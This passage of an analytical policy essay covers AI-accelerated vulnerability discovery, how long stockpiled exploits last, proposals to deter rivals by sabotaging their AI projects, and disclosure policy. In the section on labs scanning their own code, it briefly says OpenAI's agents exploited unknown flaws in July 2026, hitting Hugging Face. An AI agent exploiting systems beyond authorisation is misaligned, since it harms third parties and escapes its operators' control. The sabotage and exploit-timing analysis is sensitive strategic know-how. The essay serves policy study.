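The monthly average also makes the rise in zero-days look steadier than it was. August had 22, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026), and without that month the average is between 9 and 10. Google's annual totals also varied before 2026, with 100 zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025 (Paganini, *Google GTIG*, 2026). ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) reports the group's warning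 that vendors' release schedules and individual attack campaigns can easily sway such small monthly numbers.

The totals also vary by source. Google saw attacks on 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026. In Mosk's data, which include VulnCheck's larger catalogue, about 1% were exploited within two or three months. Google also defines a zero-day as a flaw that attackers used before a fix was publicly available. That would include a flaw first attacked after it leaked, a few days before the fix, even though nobody had stockpiled an exploit for it.

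Even if the increase is real and lasting, it could reflect better detection rather than a change in attackers' behavior. AI can help analysts identify a flaw from a few traces of an attack, as Big Sleep did with SQLite. A vendor that finds a flaw by scanning can also search old logs to see whether anyone has used it. Better detection would still matter to states, because a state would be more likely to lose an exploit each time it used one.

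Or there may be more attackers with zero-days. The criminals whose AI-assisted exploit Google caught in May had found a flaw they might previously have had to buy. If many such groups can now make their own zero-days, the number in use could rise whatever happens to state stockpiles.

Another possible explanation is that states are using up their stockpiled exploits. An agency that expects half its exploits to stop working within a year loses less by using them now, and Forrester predicted in April that states would do this. If so, the increase would be evidence that AI is emptying stockpiles, both because owners are choosing to use their exploits and because vendors are fixing the vulnerabilities. The number of zero-days should later fall, unless the owners can replace the exploits they use.

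Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam offered two explanations for why the increase was so small. AI might not yet be good enough to find important zero-days in large numbers, or states and exploit brokers might be finding many and keeping them secret. He told ITPro that the second was less likely because so many security researchers are using AI to look for zero-days. That is a weak reason, since researchers usually report what they find and intelligence agencies often don't. The first explanation is hard to reconcile with the thousands of serious flaws that Mythos Preview has found. If states were keeping their new exploits unused, Google would still have recorded only a modest increase.

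More detail about each attack would help distinguish between these explanations. If detection has improved, analysts should be uncovering more operations that began long ago. If there are more attackers, analysts should be seeing unfamiliar groups and more of the targets that ordinary criminals choose. If states are using up their stockpiles, known espionage groups should be using several well-tested exploits in quick succession, many of them for old flaws. The public monthly totals don't include these details. They are also provisional, because Google Threat Intelligence Group revises its figures as investigators discover past attacks, and some of the zero-days that attackers used in 2026 are presumably still secret.

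## Sabotage held in reserve against AI projects

Some strategists want states to be able to sabotage a rival's AI project. The best-known proposal is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) set out in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They fear that one state might try to dominate the others by building superintelligence first, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Under MAIM, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, and a state that expected this might not try.

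The name MAIM alludes to mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. Under MAIM, a state would start with covert sabotage and cyberattacks. If those failed, it could move on to missile strikes and eventually to targets unrelated to AI. The early steps depend on the shelf life of exploits, because a cyber tool has to work when the rival's project becomes dangerous, and the state making the threat can't choose that time.

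### Why supporters expect sabotage to be easy

TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an opinion piece arguing for MAIM, urges the United States to expand its cyberattack capabilities. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) answers MAIM's critics and gives several reasons why sabotage should be feasible. Training a leading model takes billions of dollars of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. Powerful states could also block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Security at most laboratories is "remarkably lax", and improving it would take time and effort that a laboratory in a race would rather spend on its models.

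Only the point about lax security has much to do with exploits, since patching software doesn't protect a large data centre from a missile. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported in January that participants in its discussions of AI and cyber risk also thought security at frontier companies was lagging behind the strategic value of their models. Both judgements predate Mythos Preview, so they don't reflect how much better laboratories have since become at finding their own flaws.

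Hendrycks and Khoja also expect a rival to have enough time to act. They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. They cite projections that this would take months to years to produce superintelligence. Critics have suggested it could take days or weeks, in which case a state would have to use whatever working tools it already had.

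### The parts of a sabotage capability

An exploit is only one part of a sabotage capability. A state also needs access to the target's systems, knowledge of how the target works, and a tool that does the damage.

| Part | Does fixing the flaw end it? | What else can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit | Yes, once the target installs the fix | A rewrite of the software, a new general protection, or replacement of the product |
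| Access already gained | Not necessarily | Detection, new passwords, or rebuilt or replaced machines |
| Knowledge of the target | No | Changes to the target's equipment, software or procedures |
| Damaging tool | Usually not | Changes to the equipment it is meant to damage, or discovery of the tool |

Access can outlast the exploit that provided it, because fixing the flaw doesn't remove intruders who are already inside. A state that fears losing an exploit can therefore use it early to plant a hidden foothold. The main risk to the state is then that defenders will find the foothold.

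A spy's knowledge of a target goes out of date when the target changes. If a laboratory moves its training to a new data centre, or rewrites the software that manages it, some of the spy's information becomes useless, even if the laboratory doesn't know that anyone collected it. Sabotage tools can go out of date in the same way, because their makers design them for particular equipment.

Losing one part can disable the whole capability. A state may have an exact copy of a cooling system and a program that disables it, but the program is useless if the state has lost its only way into the network. A state with access to the network but outdated knowledge of the equipment may cause only a minor fault that engineers soon repair. If each of the four parts had an independent 90% chance of being usable when needed, the chance that all four would be usable is about 66%.

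The surviving parts do make replacement quicker, unless the laboratory has also replaced the equipment they were made for.

### Would a cyber operation stop a project?

*Refining MAIM*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that gives its author's own views, argues that sabotage would delay an AI project without stopping it. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could then go back to a copy of the model saved before the damage.

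Attacks on hardware have limits too. According to the essay, even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. An AI project may use several kinds of hardware at sites run by different organisations, and staff who noticed an attack could switch off the power before it spread to most of the hardware.

The author also draws on two tabletop exercises about the race to superintelligence. The American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other's projects and slowed both down, but the author never saw AI development stop, even after unrestricted cyber warfare or missile strikes. This is weak evidence, because the results of such games depend on what the players and organisers already believe about sabotage. The point about saved copies is stronger, because it holds even if the attacker gets in every time.

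Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, add that a developer can rebuild a data centre or move its training elsewhere, whereas nuclear retaliation is almost certain to cause devastation. They argue that a state can't credibly threaten sabotage unless it is confident the sabotage would work.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping a determined rival. Sabotage would slow the project and show that the attacker was prepared to go further. Even the threat could make the rival divert money from research to defence. This is a reasonable case for using sabotage to gain time, but MAIM is supposed to discourage states from trying at all. A government that expects superintelligence to bring lasting dominance might well accept a few months' delay.

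Sabotage could also damage a developer's trust in its own model. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, suggests that China might hide malicious code in an American training run, or claim that it had, so that the United States would be afraid to use the model for sensitive military work. A false claim wouldn't require a working exploit, but the developer would know that its rival had good reason to bluff.

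Delaney puts the chance that MAIM would slow AI development by at least six months at about 25%. This is the product of three estimates: a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60% chance that it would then carry out attacks causing such a delay, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. All three are personal judgements. The attacks include assassinations, missile strikes and nuclear detonations, so the chance that cyber sabotage alone would cause such a delay should be lower.

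### A target that can search its own systems first

A frontier laboratory has its strongest model before outsiders do. It can use that model to search its own code for vulnerabilities and fix them without waiting for a vendor. An exploit that a rival found with an older model may stop working after the first scan.

Under MAIM, a rival would most need its exploits when the project was close to superintelligence, and by then the laboratory's models would be better than ever at finding flaws. Mazarr argues more broadly in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that a side that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could then prevent the attack.

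James Fearon, in the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), considers what would happen if one side's AI could find all of the other's exploits. That side could gain a large military advantage, at least for a while, though Fearon does not know whether this is realistic. If both sides had such an AI, he says, the net effect would be unclear.

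A laboratory gains this protection only if it assigns staff and computing power to the search, then installs the fixes on machines it may be reluctant to interrupt. It also relies on cloud companies, chip makers and other suppliers whose code it may not be able to read. Hugging Face works in AI but was still among the victims when OpenAI's agents exploited unknown flaws in July 2026.

### Flaws in AI software

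Google counted 2,076 vulnerabilities in AI-related software from January 2025 to August 2026, according to Help Net Security. More than 1,500 of these became public in the first eight months of 2026. The monthly rate roughly quadrupled, from fewer than 50 in 2025 to at least 187 in 2026. Across all software, the number of new public vulnerability records only a little more than doubled over a similar period.

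We would expect such growth in new programs that people wrote quickly and are now searching with AI. It suggests that attackers will be able to replace the exploits they lose. But the count includes only public flaws, many of which will already have fixes, so it doesn't show how many secret flaws remain.

The type of software affected also matters. Half of the flaws disclosed in 2026 were in orchestration frameworks such as Flowise and Langflow, which people use to connect AI agents to other programs and data. A flaw there may expose a company that uses AI but would not necessarily help an attacker reach the computers that train a frontier model. Another 212 flaws were in programs that run finished models, such as vLLM and Ollama. Some of these could let an attacker copy a model, which is theft rather than sabotage. Laboratories also write some of their own software, and flaws in that private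 code may never appear in a public count.

Investigators have confirmed attacks using only a handful of the 2,076 flaws, including one in the AI gateway LiteLLM and two in Langflow. As with other software, they may have missed quiet espionage.

AI software also changes quickly, and each rewrite can introduce new flaws and accidentally remove old ones. An attacker who can build an exploit within days may always find something to use, but an exploit stored for a crisis two years away is unlikely to last. AI software is therefore a better target for a state that can build new exploits quickly than for one that relies on a reserve.

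### Power, cooling and people

A data centre's building systems, such as power and cooling, change more slowly than its computers, and operators are often reluctant to interrupt them to install a fix. A laboratory's AI may find a flaw in a cooling controller, but the laboratory still needs a fix from the manufacturer and permission from whoever runs the building. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, doubts that states can deter the development of superintelligence, but suggests they might influence a rival by threatening the energy supplies and facilities it needs.

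Operators can also protect equipment without fixing the flaw. Guests on ChinaTalk's podcast recommended separating the network that controls machinery from the office network, a step that does not require AI. They thought that defenders have a big advantage in being able to choose how their own networks are arranged, but that too few use it. Building this separation into a new data centre is easier than adding it to an old power station.

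Finding every flaw in the laboratory's code would not stop someone from logging in with a stolen password, or stop an insider who already has permission to change important systems. Such access can still expire, because the laboratory may change the password or the insider may leave. If AI makes exploits unreliable, states will probably put more effort into stealing credentials and recruiting insiders.

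Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, points out that protecting most of an AI project may have little value if the attacker can choose a remaining weak point. This is a strong argument that a determined state could cause some damage, but a weaker one that it could cause enough, since the easiest place to get in may be far from anything essential to the project. Mueller also observes that attacks small enough to hide or deny may achieve less.

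### A threat that neither side can check

A cyber tool is harder to demonstrate than a missile, which a state can test on its own territory while its rivals watch. If the state shows that the tool works on a particular laboratory, the laboratory may learn what to fix. The state can practise on a replica, but the replica may not have the laboratory's latest changes. A test on the real system would be more convincing, but the defenders might notice it.

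Buchanan told ChinaTalk that a model like Mythos Preview might have some deterrent value because it raises the status of the country that has it, although a state that used it for attack would want to keep it secret. He thinks cyber operations are better for secretly changing a rival's position, like stacking a deck of cards, than for persuading the rival to act differently. Lonergan likewise expects secrecy to make it especially hard to deter anyone by revealing military AI capabilities.

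The owner may not know whether it can still carry out its threat. The laboratory might have removed the flaw in a routine update, or found the foothold and left it in place to watch the intruder. The faster exploits expire, the more likely an owner who is afraid to check is to be relying on one that no longer works.

Even if the tool gets in, its owner may not know what it will do. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) identifies three reasons why publicly known cyber operations have mostly fallen short of strategic expectations: their effects are hard to predict, secrecy rules are complicated, and experts are scarce. He expects AI to help mainly with the shortage of experts. A state could then have many more operations ready and still be unsure whether any of them would stop a training run.

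The target is also uncertain. Fearon points out that a state doesn't know whether an enemy has penetrated its systems, and when something fails, it may not know whether to blame the enemy or its own mistake. He thinks this could make states slightly more cautious about starting complex military operations. A government might likewise hesitate to stake its security on an AI project that a rival could have compromised.

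Hendrycks and Khoja welcome some ambiguity. American generals have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival seems willing to test how destructive it would have to be. But that ambiguity is about when the United States would respond, since nobody doubts that its nuclear weapons work. When a state relies on a stored exploit, rivals can also doubt whether it could carry out its threat.

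The two doubts have different effects because the stakes differ. A 10% chance of losing a city would frighten any government, while a 10% chance of a two-month delay to an AI project is an expected loss of about six days.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM doesn't depend on identifying the attacker, since the risk of sabotage can deter a state even if it doesn't know who would carry it out. But the developer still has to realise that the failure was sabotage. Stuxnet's damage looked like ordinary breakdowns, which protected the malware but could hardly have served as a warning. An attacker under MAIM therefore has to choose between hiding the sabotage, which protects its tools, and revealing it, which may deter the rival.

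Mazarr thinks MAIM gets the logic of nuclear deterrence backwards because it depends on each side being ready to strike first. Cold War stability, in his account, depended on each side being able to retaliate after an attack, so that neither could gain by striking first. Stored exploits are especially unsuited to a stable balance because a software update can remove one side's threat by accident, without either government noticing.

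Doubts about cyber sabotage could also make missile strikes more tempting. For people who prefer MAIM to an American race for superintelligence, Delaney therefore lists as one option keeping laboratories below the strictest security standard so that cyberattacks would still work. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly advise states not to harden AI projects in ways that rivals might see as a drastic escalation. But the weaknesses that let governments sabotage a laboratory could also let thieves steal its models, which might spread the dangerous technology that MAIM is meant to restrain.

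The target can also make threats. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends that the United States commit to responses such as economic sanctions if another state attacks its AI infrastructure or steals its models. It proposes a detailed, mostly classified internal plan and a shorter, deliberately less specific public statement. A threat of sanctions doesn't expire when a vendor fixes a flaw, so the defender's threats may be easier to keep credible than the saboteur's.

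### Threatening to rebuild

A state could base its threat on how quickly it can build new tools. It would claim that it could make a way into the laboratory within weeks, and another after that, rather than claim to have one today. No single fix would take this ability away.

The state could safely demonstrate some of its ability by finding serious flaws in unrelated products and reporting them to the vendors. It could also use one exploit as a warning early in a crisis. Hendrycks and Khoja expect early, limited sabotage to show a rival that it has crossed a line, but a state with only one good exploit might not want to use it up on a warning.

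How fast the state would have to rebuild depends on how much each operation delays the project. Suppose each one sets the project back by D months and the state can carry out a new one every L months. The project then advances at a fraction of its normal speed equal to

1 − D/L

If each operation delays the project by two months and the state needs six months to prepare the next, a project that would have taken two years takes three. If the state can attack every three months, the project takes six years. If it can attack every two months or more often, the project never finishes. If only half the operations succeed, the average delay per operation halves, and the state has to attack twice as often for the same effect. In the exercises the MIRI essay describes, sabotage seems to have slowed projects without stopping them.

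Sophisticated operations have so far taken months of planning and thousands of hours of work, according to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank. It argues that sufficiently capable AI could remove this bottleneck. If so, a threat to rebuild would become more credible, and attempts that require few resources would be worth making even with poor odds. Mueller notes that a low chance of success does little to deter an attack if trying takes almost no effort.

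Finding flaws in unrelated products doesn't show that a state can get into a well-defended AI laboratory, understand its current systems or damage them. The laboratory would also learn from each attack, so later operations would probably take longer to prepare and do less harm.

States that are falling behind in AI have the most reason to sabotage a project, and Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China because it has no other way to compete. Such a state would search for flaws with worse models than the laboratory uses to remove them. This disadvantage may be small for some tasks, such as writing browser exploits, where an open-weight model soon caught up with Mythos Preview. It also matters less for power and cooling equipment, where fixes arrive slowly even when someone finds the flaw early.

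Defenders can respond by making each attack less harmful. Mazarr wants states to spread out their AI infrastructure, build in spare capacity and promise not to attack each other's projects. Mueller adds that many such measures threaten nobody, although they can be expensive. Spreading out infrastructure and adding spare capacity also limit the damage from insiders and from exploits that no scan has found. If a laboratory can restart from a clean copy within a week, a state would have to sabotage it about once a week to keep it from operating.

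To delay an AI project for long, a state would probably need a tool that does physical damage, since a project can restore a model from a clean copy but not a wrecked power or cooling system. Such a tool depends heavily on knowledge of the particular site, as Stuxnet did, so a state that can find new exploits every week may still need a long time to prepare one.

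## Whether to use, keep or disclose an exploit that may soon expire

A state that holds a working exploit can use it now, keep it for later, or tell the vendor so that everyone gets a fix. If exploits expire faster, keeping one becomes less attractive, but that doesn't determine whether the state should use the exploit or disclose the flaw.

### A threshold for use

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, model the choice between using an exploit and keeping it. Each year the owner knows what it would gain by using the exploit now, which they call the stakes. The stakes might be high in a war and low in a quiet year. The owner can't foresee the stakes in any particular future year, only how likely different levels are. Two probabilities describe the exploit:

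- **Stealth, S,** is the chance that it will still work next year if the owner uses it now.
- **Persistence, P,** is the chance that it will still work next year if the owner does not.

Persistence and stealth depend on the target as well as the exploit. Persistence is lower against a target that installs updates promptly, and stealth is lower against one that monitors its network closely.

Let V be the expected value of having the exploit at the start of a year, before the owner learns that year's stakes. Let w be the discount factor, so that a gain of 1 next year is worth w today. If the stakes are s, using the exploit is worth s + wSV and keeping it is worth wPV. The owner should therefore use it when

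s ≥ w(P − S)V

The right-hand side is the threshold. Lower persistence lowers the threshold, because an exploit that will probably be gone next year is hardly worth saving. High stealth also lowers it, because the owner can expect to use the exploit again.

Suppose an exploit works only once, so S = 0, the stakes are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and w is 0.9. The threshold T is then 0.9PV. Each year the owner gets the larger of s and T, which averages (1 + T²)/2, so V = (1 + T²)/2. Writing a for 0.9P and solving the two equations gives

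T = (1 − √(1 − a²)) / a

The table uses the yearly survival rates implied by RAND's mean life and by expiry five times as fast.

| | 87% survive a year | 48% survive a year |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for use | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Chance of use in the first year | 52% | 77% |
| Chance that the exploit expires unused | 11% | 13% |
| Value of holding it, V | 0.62 | 0.53 |

An owner who used every exploit immediately, whatever the stakes, would gain 0.5 on average. Being able to wait adds about 0.12 at the slower expiry rate and only 0.03 at the faster one. An agency that failed to notice the shift to faster expiry and kept its old threshold of 0.48 would let about a third of its exploits expire unused and do slightly worse than an agency that never waited.

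### Rare crises, replacements and detection

The threshold falls less in practice if a few rare events matter far more than the rest. Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with a die with faces worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 instead of 1 to 6. The best policies for a single-use exploit are as follows.

| Possible stakes | 87% survive a year | 48% survive a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | Use at 4 or more (half of years) | Use at 2 or more (five years in six) |
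| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 | Use at 16 or more (a third of years) | Use at 8 or more (half of years) |

With the second die, the owner should still wait half the time, even though the exploit will probably no longer work in a year. Sabotage reserved for a war resembles the second die, while routine espionage is closer to the first, because reading a ministry's email is worth something in most years.

The model also assumes that an owner who loses an exploit never gets another. If an owner without one instead has a 50% chance each year of acquiring a replacement, the threshold in the example with stakes between 0 and 1 is about 0.20 when 87% of exploits survive a year and 0.11 when 48% do. Easy replacement therefore encourages early use about as strongly as fast expiry does. If states began using exploits more freely, the reason could be that defenders were emptying the states' stockpiles or that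 AI had made restocking easy.

If AI helps analysts identify a flaw from a few traces of an attack, exploits become less stealthy, and an owner should save them for something more important. In Axelrod and Iliev's example, where the roll of an ordinary die sets the stakes and persistence is 0.8, an exploit with a stealth of 0.7 is worth using on any roll, but one with a stealth of 0.4 is worth using only on a 3 or higher.

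Axelrod and Iliev's main historical example is Stuxnet. It needed four zero-days, so its persistence was probably low, but its designers hid it well enough to avoid detection for 17 months. The model predicts that an owner would use such a weapon as soon as possible, and its makers apparently did. They contrast this with China's halt to rare-earth exports during a 2010 dispute with Japan. China could have kept that threat for years, but using it once led other countries to invest in their own production. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China should have waited for higher stakes. These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, because Axelrod and Iliev judged the stakes, stealth and persistence after they knew what had happened.

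### Would agencies spend their stockpiles early?

Axelrod and Iliev predicted in 2014 that more searching for flaws would lower persistence and lead owners to use exploits sooner. They estimated that persistence for browser flaws was close to 1, since other people had rediscovered only 3 to 5% of them in three years. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, a forum post titled *Will intelligence agencies and hackers be incentivized to burn their stockpiled 0-days* applied the same reasoning to AI. If owners expect vendors to find their flaws soon, they have little time to use them, so the months after the announcement could be especially dangerous.

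The post, whose author disclaims any substantial background in cybersecurity, also gives four reasons for doubt. One is that Mythos Preview may not find the kind of flaw that states value most, in which case the persistence of exploits for those flaws has hardly changed. Another is that an important future use may be worth so much more than a routine one that waiting still makes sense.

The third reason, which is only partly right, is that agencies expecting to get similar AI tools may value their current exploits less and feel less urgency to use them. With replacements available, faster expiry lowers the threshold by 0.09 instead of 0.25, so the added risk of losing an exploit matters less. But the threshold is lower even before expiry speeds up, because an owner who can replace an exploit has less reason to save it.

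Finally, AI's hacking skills had been improving quickly for six months, so attentive agencies might have foreseen the problem and used some exploits early, before April. A comparison of attacks before and after the announcement would then understate how much early use there was.

Evidence that holders are using exploits early would have to link attacks to how soon the exploits were expected to expire. Exploits for Windows and the major browsers, which vendors are searching intensively, should start to appear in attacks on less important targets. The use of exploits for products that few people are scanning should change less.

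No public evidence yet shows agencies doing this. Help Net Security reports that Google counted a rise in zero-day attacks in 2026, but the count doesn't show how long attackers had held each exploit before using it. Axelrod and Iliev also predicted that exploit prices would fall, but a fall would be ambiguous, because a larger supply would lower prices even if exploits lasted as long as before.

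### When to tell the vendor

The Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) is meant to ensure that the US government discloses a flaw when the interest in fixing it exceeds the interest in exploiting it. According to Clary, each fix closes off a legitimate target, but some flaws expose so many American people and businesses that the intelligence isn't worth the danger. Disclosure can also waste the work that went into an exploit and reveal secrets about operations.

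A simple calculation shows why rediscovery matters. Suppose an exploit provides intelligence worth b a year, a rival finds the same flaw at a rate of a per year, and the rival would then do harm H before anyone fixed it. Leaving aside the costs of disclosure itself, keeping the flaw makes sense only while

b > aH

If b is 10, H is 200 and the rival's yearly rate is 2%, the expected harm is 4 a year and the government should keep the flaw. If the rival's rate rises to 10%, the expected harm is 20 a year and the government should disclose the flaw.

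The formula omits the rate at which defenders find the flaw, because a fix ends both the benefit and the danger. If a vendor is about to find the flaw, the government gives up little by reporting it but also protects users only briefly. Rediscovery by defenders matters mainly as a sign of what rivals can find with similar tools. In 2017 Clary cited two experts, Dave Aitel and Matt Tait, who saw no clear evidence that Russian and Chinese exploits relied on the same flaws as American ones. Their observation is less reassuring now that many searchers use the same AI models. Google's *Expanding Transparency* reports 15 times as many duplicate bug reports as in 2023, although some may concern flaws of no use to a spy.

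Disclosure protects users only if it leads to a fix. Michael Sulmeyer, the former Pentagon official, told ChinaTalk that he strongly supports the VEP but that it is disappointing when the government warns a company and the company is slow to act. In that case, the government has given up an exploit while users remain exposed.

In *After the Flood* (September 2026), Jason Healey and Michael Daniel call for the United States to move beyond the VEP. They argue that the coming surge in AI-discovered flaws requires changes to how the government retains flaws for offensive operations. They also recall that NSA hackers considered some flaws so dangerous that they wanted to tell the vendor, so the choice has never been simply a dispute between spies and defenders. The security company Rapid7 has called for updates to the VEP, more investment in public vulnerability databases, and standard disclosures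 of what AI models can do.

A case-by-case process may struggle partly because of the number of flaws. The exploit developer that RAND studied accumulated 207 exploits over 14 years, few enough for officials to discuss individually. An agency with a model like Mythos Preview could have thousands of candidates within weeks. It might adopt a general rule, such as disclosing any flaw that a widely available model can find, since rivals can run that model too. But those are also the flaws that the agency has most reason to exploit quickly. A rule that allowed a few months of use before disclosure would satisfy the agency but leave users of the affected software exposed in the meantime.

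### AI companies with lists of unfixed flaws

Governments are no longer the only organisations that have to make such choices on a large scale. Ben Buchanan, who advises Anthropic, told ChinaTalk that Project Glasswing was an attempt at an almost multinational equities process run by a private company. A company that plans to disclose everything it finds still has to decide whom to tell first and how long to keep the details secret.

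In April, more than 99% of the thousands of flaws Anthropic had found were still undisclosed, according to Sonatype's *The AI Vulnerability Storm*. Anthropic published a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding so that it can later prove what it knew without revealing the flaw now. *The AI arms race everyone's ignoring* (2026), a security company's commentary published by Federal News Network in June, complained that the United States had built the best tools for finding flaws but had no policy for handling the results.

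Vendors also hold unfixed flaws. ProPublica's *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* describes a recorded Microsoft meeting in mid-May. In April alone, Mythos Preview had found 90 "critical" and 141 "important" bugs in SharePoint, the company's collaboration software, and it was finding them faster than engineers could fix them. A manager urged staff to hurry because the company was treating 31 May as the day the rest of the world would catch up. Microsoft planned to deal with moderate flaws later, although Mythos can combine several bugs into one attack.

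A state with a SharePoint exploit could learn from such a list that its flaw might soon be fixed, while a state without one could steal the list to restock quickly. The theft of the NSA's tools showed that even an intelligence agency can fail to protect such a collection.

Researchers are now shortening the time they keep flaws secret. In November 2026 Anthropic cut its 90-day deadline to 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for others. It said it was seeing more rediscovery and could no longer expect a flaw to stay private for months, according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*. Google's Project Zero will move from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. It will publish details on schedule even if the vendor has no fix, and it has dropped the extra 30 days it used to give users to install one.

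Vendors told Project Zero that a sudden change would hand unfixed bugs to attackers. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) reports that vendors also feared having to fix Project Zero's bugs before more serious ones from other people. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned that maintainers would eventually burn out and give up. If the critics are right, stockpiled exploits will become public sooner but won't stop working any sooner.

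OpenAI has proposed a different kind of procedure for critical flaws in very widely used software, based on its two-month response to the PHP flaws. Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026) describes five stages:

1. Maintainers and researchers confirm the flaw and test a fix, using AI to look for ways around it.
2. Affected organisations, such as software distributors and hosting companies, get time to prepare.
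3. The responders bring in governments.
4. Maintainers tell a wider circle of distributors and operators.
5. After the fix comes out, the responders publish guidance and help people install it.

Maintainers would decide who learns of the flaw early, based on each organisation's role in protecting others, how much time it needs and whether it can keep a secret. Some would learn only what signs of an attack to look for, while others would get a working exploit. Each new participant makes preparation easier and a leak more likely, as the PHP response showed. OpenAI is also asking whether governments or operators should use a flaw to repair systems they own but can no longer log in to. An exploit might be the only practical way to fix old equipment that nobody can update normally.

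### Governments that learn of flaws before there is a fix

The US government launched its own clearinghouse for vulnerability reports, Gold Eagle, on 14 July 2026. A June executive order had directed the Treasury to create it in consultation with other agencies, including the Pentagon, acting through the NSA's director. Companies take part voluntarily, according to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*. Its software checks incoming reports, removes duplicates and passes suitable ones to the system CISA already uses for coordinated disclosure (ExecutiveGov, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*).

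Critics doubt that Gold Eagle will get many more flaws fixed. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management* that the programme "risks optimizing the wrong bottleneck". Better coordination doesn't supply engineers or time to shut systems down for repairs, and Krell said federal agencies were already missing deadlines for fixing flaws known to be exploited. Experts interviewed in Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) called the government's promises overblown but thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to fix first.

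A company deciding whether to report a flaw to Gold Eagle would also want to know whether agencies that conduct offensive operations can read the report before there is a fix. At launch, the administration had not specified which agency would run Gold Eagle day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Publishing the rules on access would help. Gold Eagle could also publish how often independent finders report the same flaw, which would give the VEP better evidence about rediscovery.

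Since September 2021, China has required companies that provide network products to report flaws in them to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about them. The rules also restrict publishing details of a flaw before a fix exists and forbid sharing those details with foreign organisations other than the product's provider. An American researcher who reports a flaw to a Chinese vendor may therefore also be informing the Chinese state. With a 30-day disclosure deadline, the state could know about the flaw four weeks before the public does.

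A steady flow of reports could partly replace a stockpile if China's intelligence services exploit the flaws that companies report, though the reporting rule doesn't prove that they do. A government that received 500 usable flaws a year, each unfixed for 30 days, would have about 41 available at any time. That number would rise with faster discovery and fall with faster repair. These flaws would suit quick espionage better than sabotage that takes a year to prepare.

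### The NSA's request about cryptography

Anthropic and OpenAI also each found secret weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption while testing unreleased models. Both companies and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA that their work was advancing much faster than expected, according to VandeHei (2026) in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. They had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

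On 3 December 2026 The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic in recent weeks to pause their cryptography research. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it. Faisal attributes the request to fear that AI was close to breaking the encryption that protects the internet. VandeHei adds that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the work. Neither Faisal nor VandeHei lists saving the weaknesses for American spying among the reasons.

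Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement on 5 December that did not mention the request or announce a pause. They said they had reported the weaknesses promptly, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They also said that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. In Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), the news agency AFP took the statement to mean that their testing was continuing. VandeHei reported the next day that it was unclear whether all the companies had paused.

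The officials' fear and the companies' reply concern different risks. A pause would leave less for a spy to steal, but it would not slow a rival working independently. If theft is the greater danger, tighter security might achieve much of what a pause would, while still letting defenders learn which systems are weak.

The NSA publicly warned on 2 December that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some encryption, and urged organisations to adopt newer standards that rely on different mathematics. The government and the companies kept the technical details secret. This partial disclosure gives defenders time, but it also lets rivals know that there is something to find, and a rough hint has already helped AI agents locate software flaws.

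Encryption takes much longer to replace than an ordinary flaw takes to fix. American and British authorities had aimed to finish replacing it by the start of 2031, while Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027. The old weaknesses will keep some of their value even after the upgrade, because it won't protect messages that a rival has already recorded. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later, according to WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems*.
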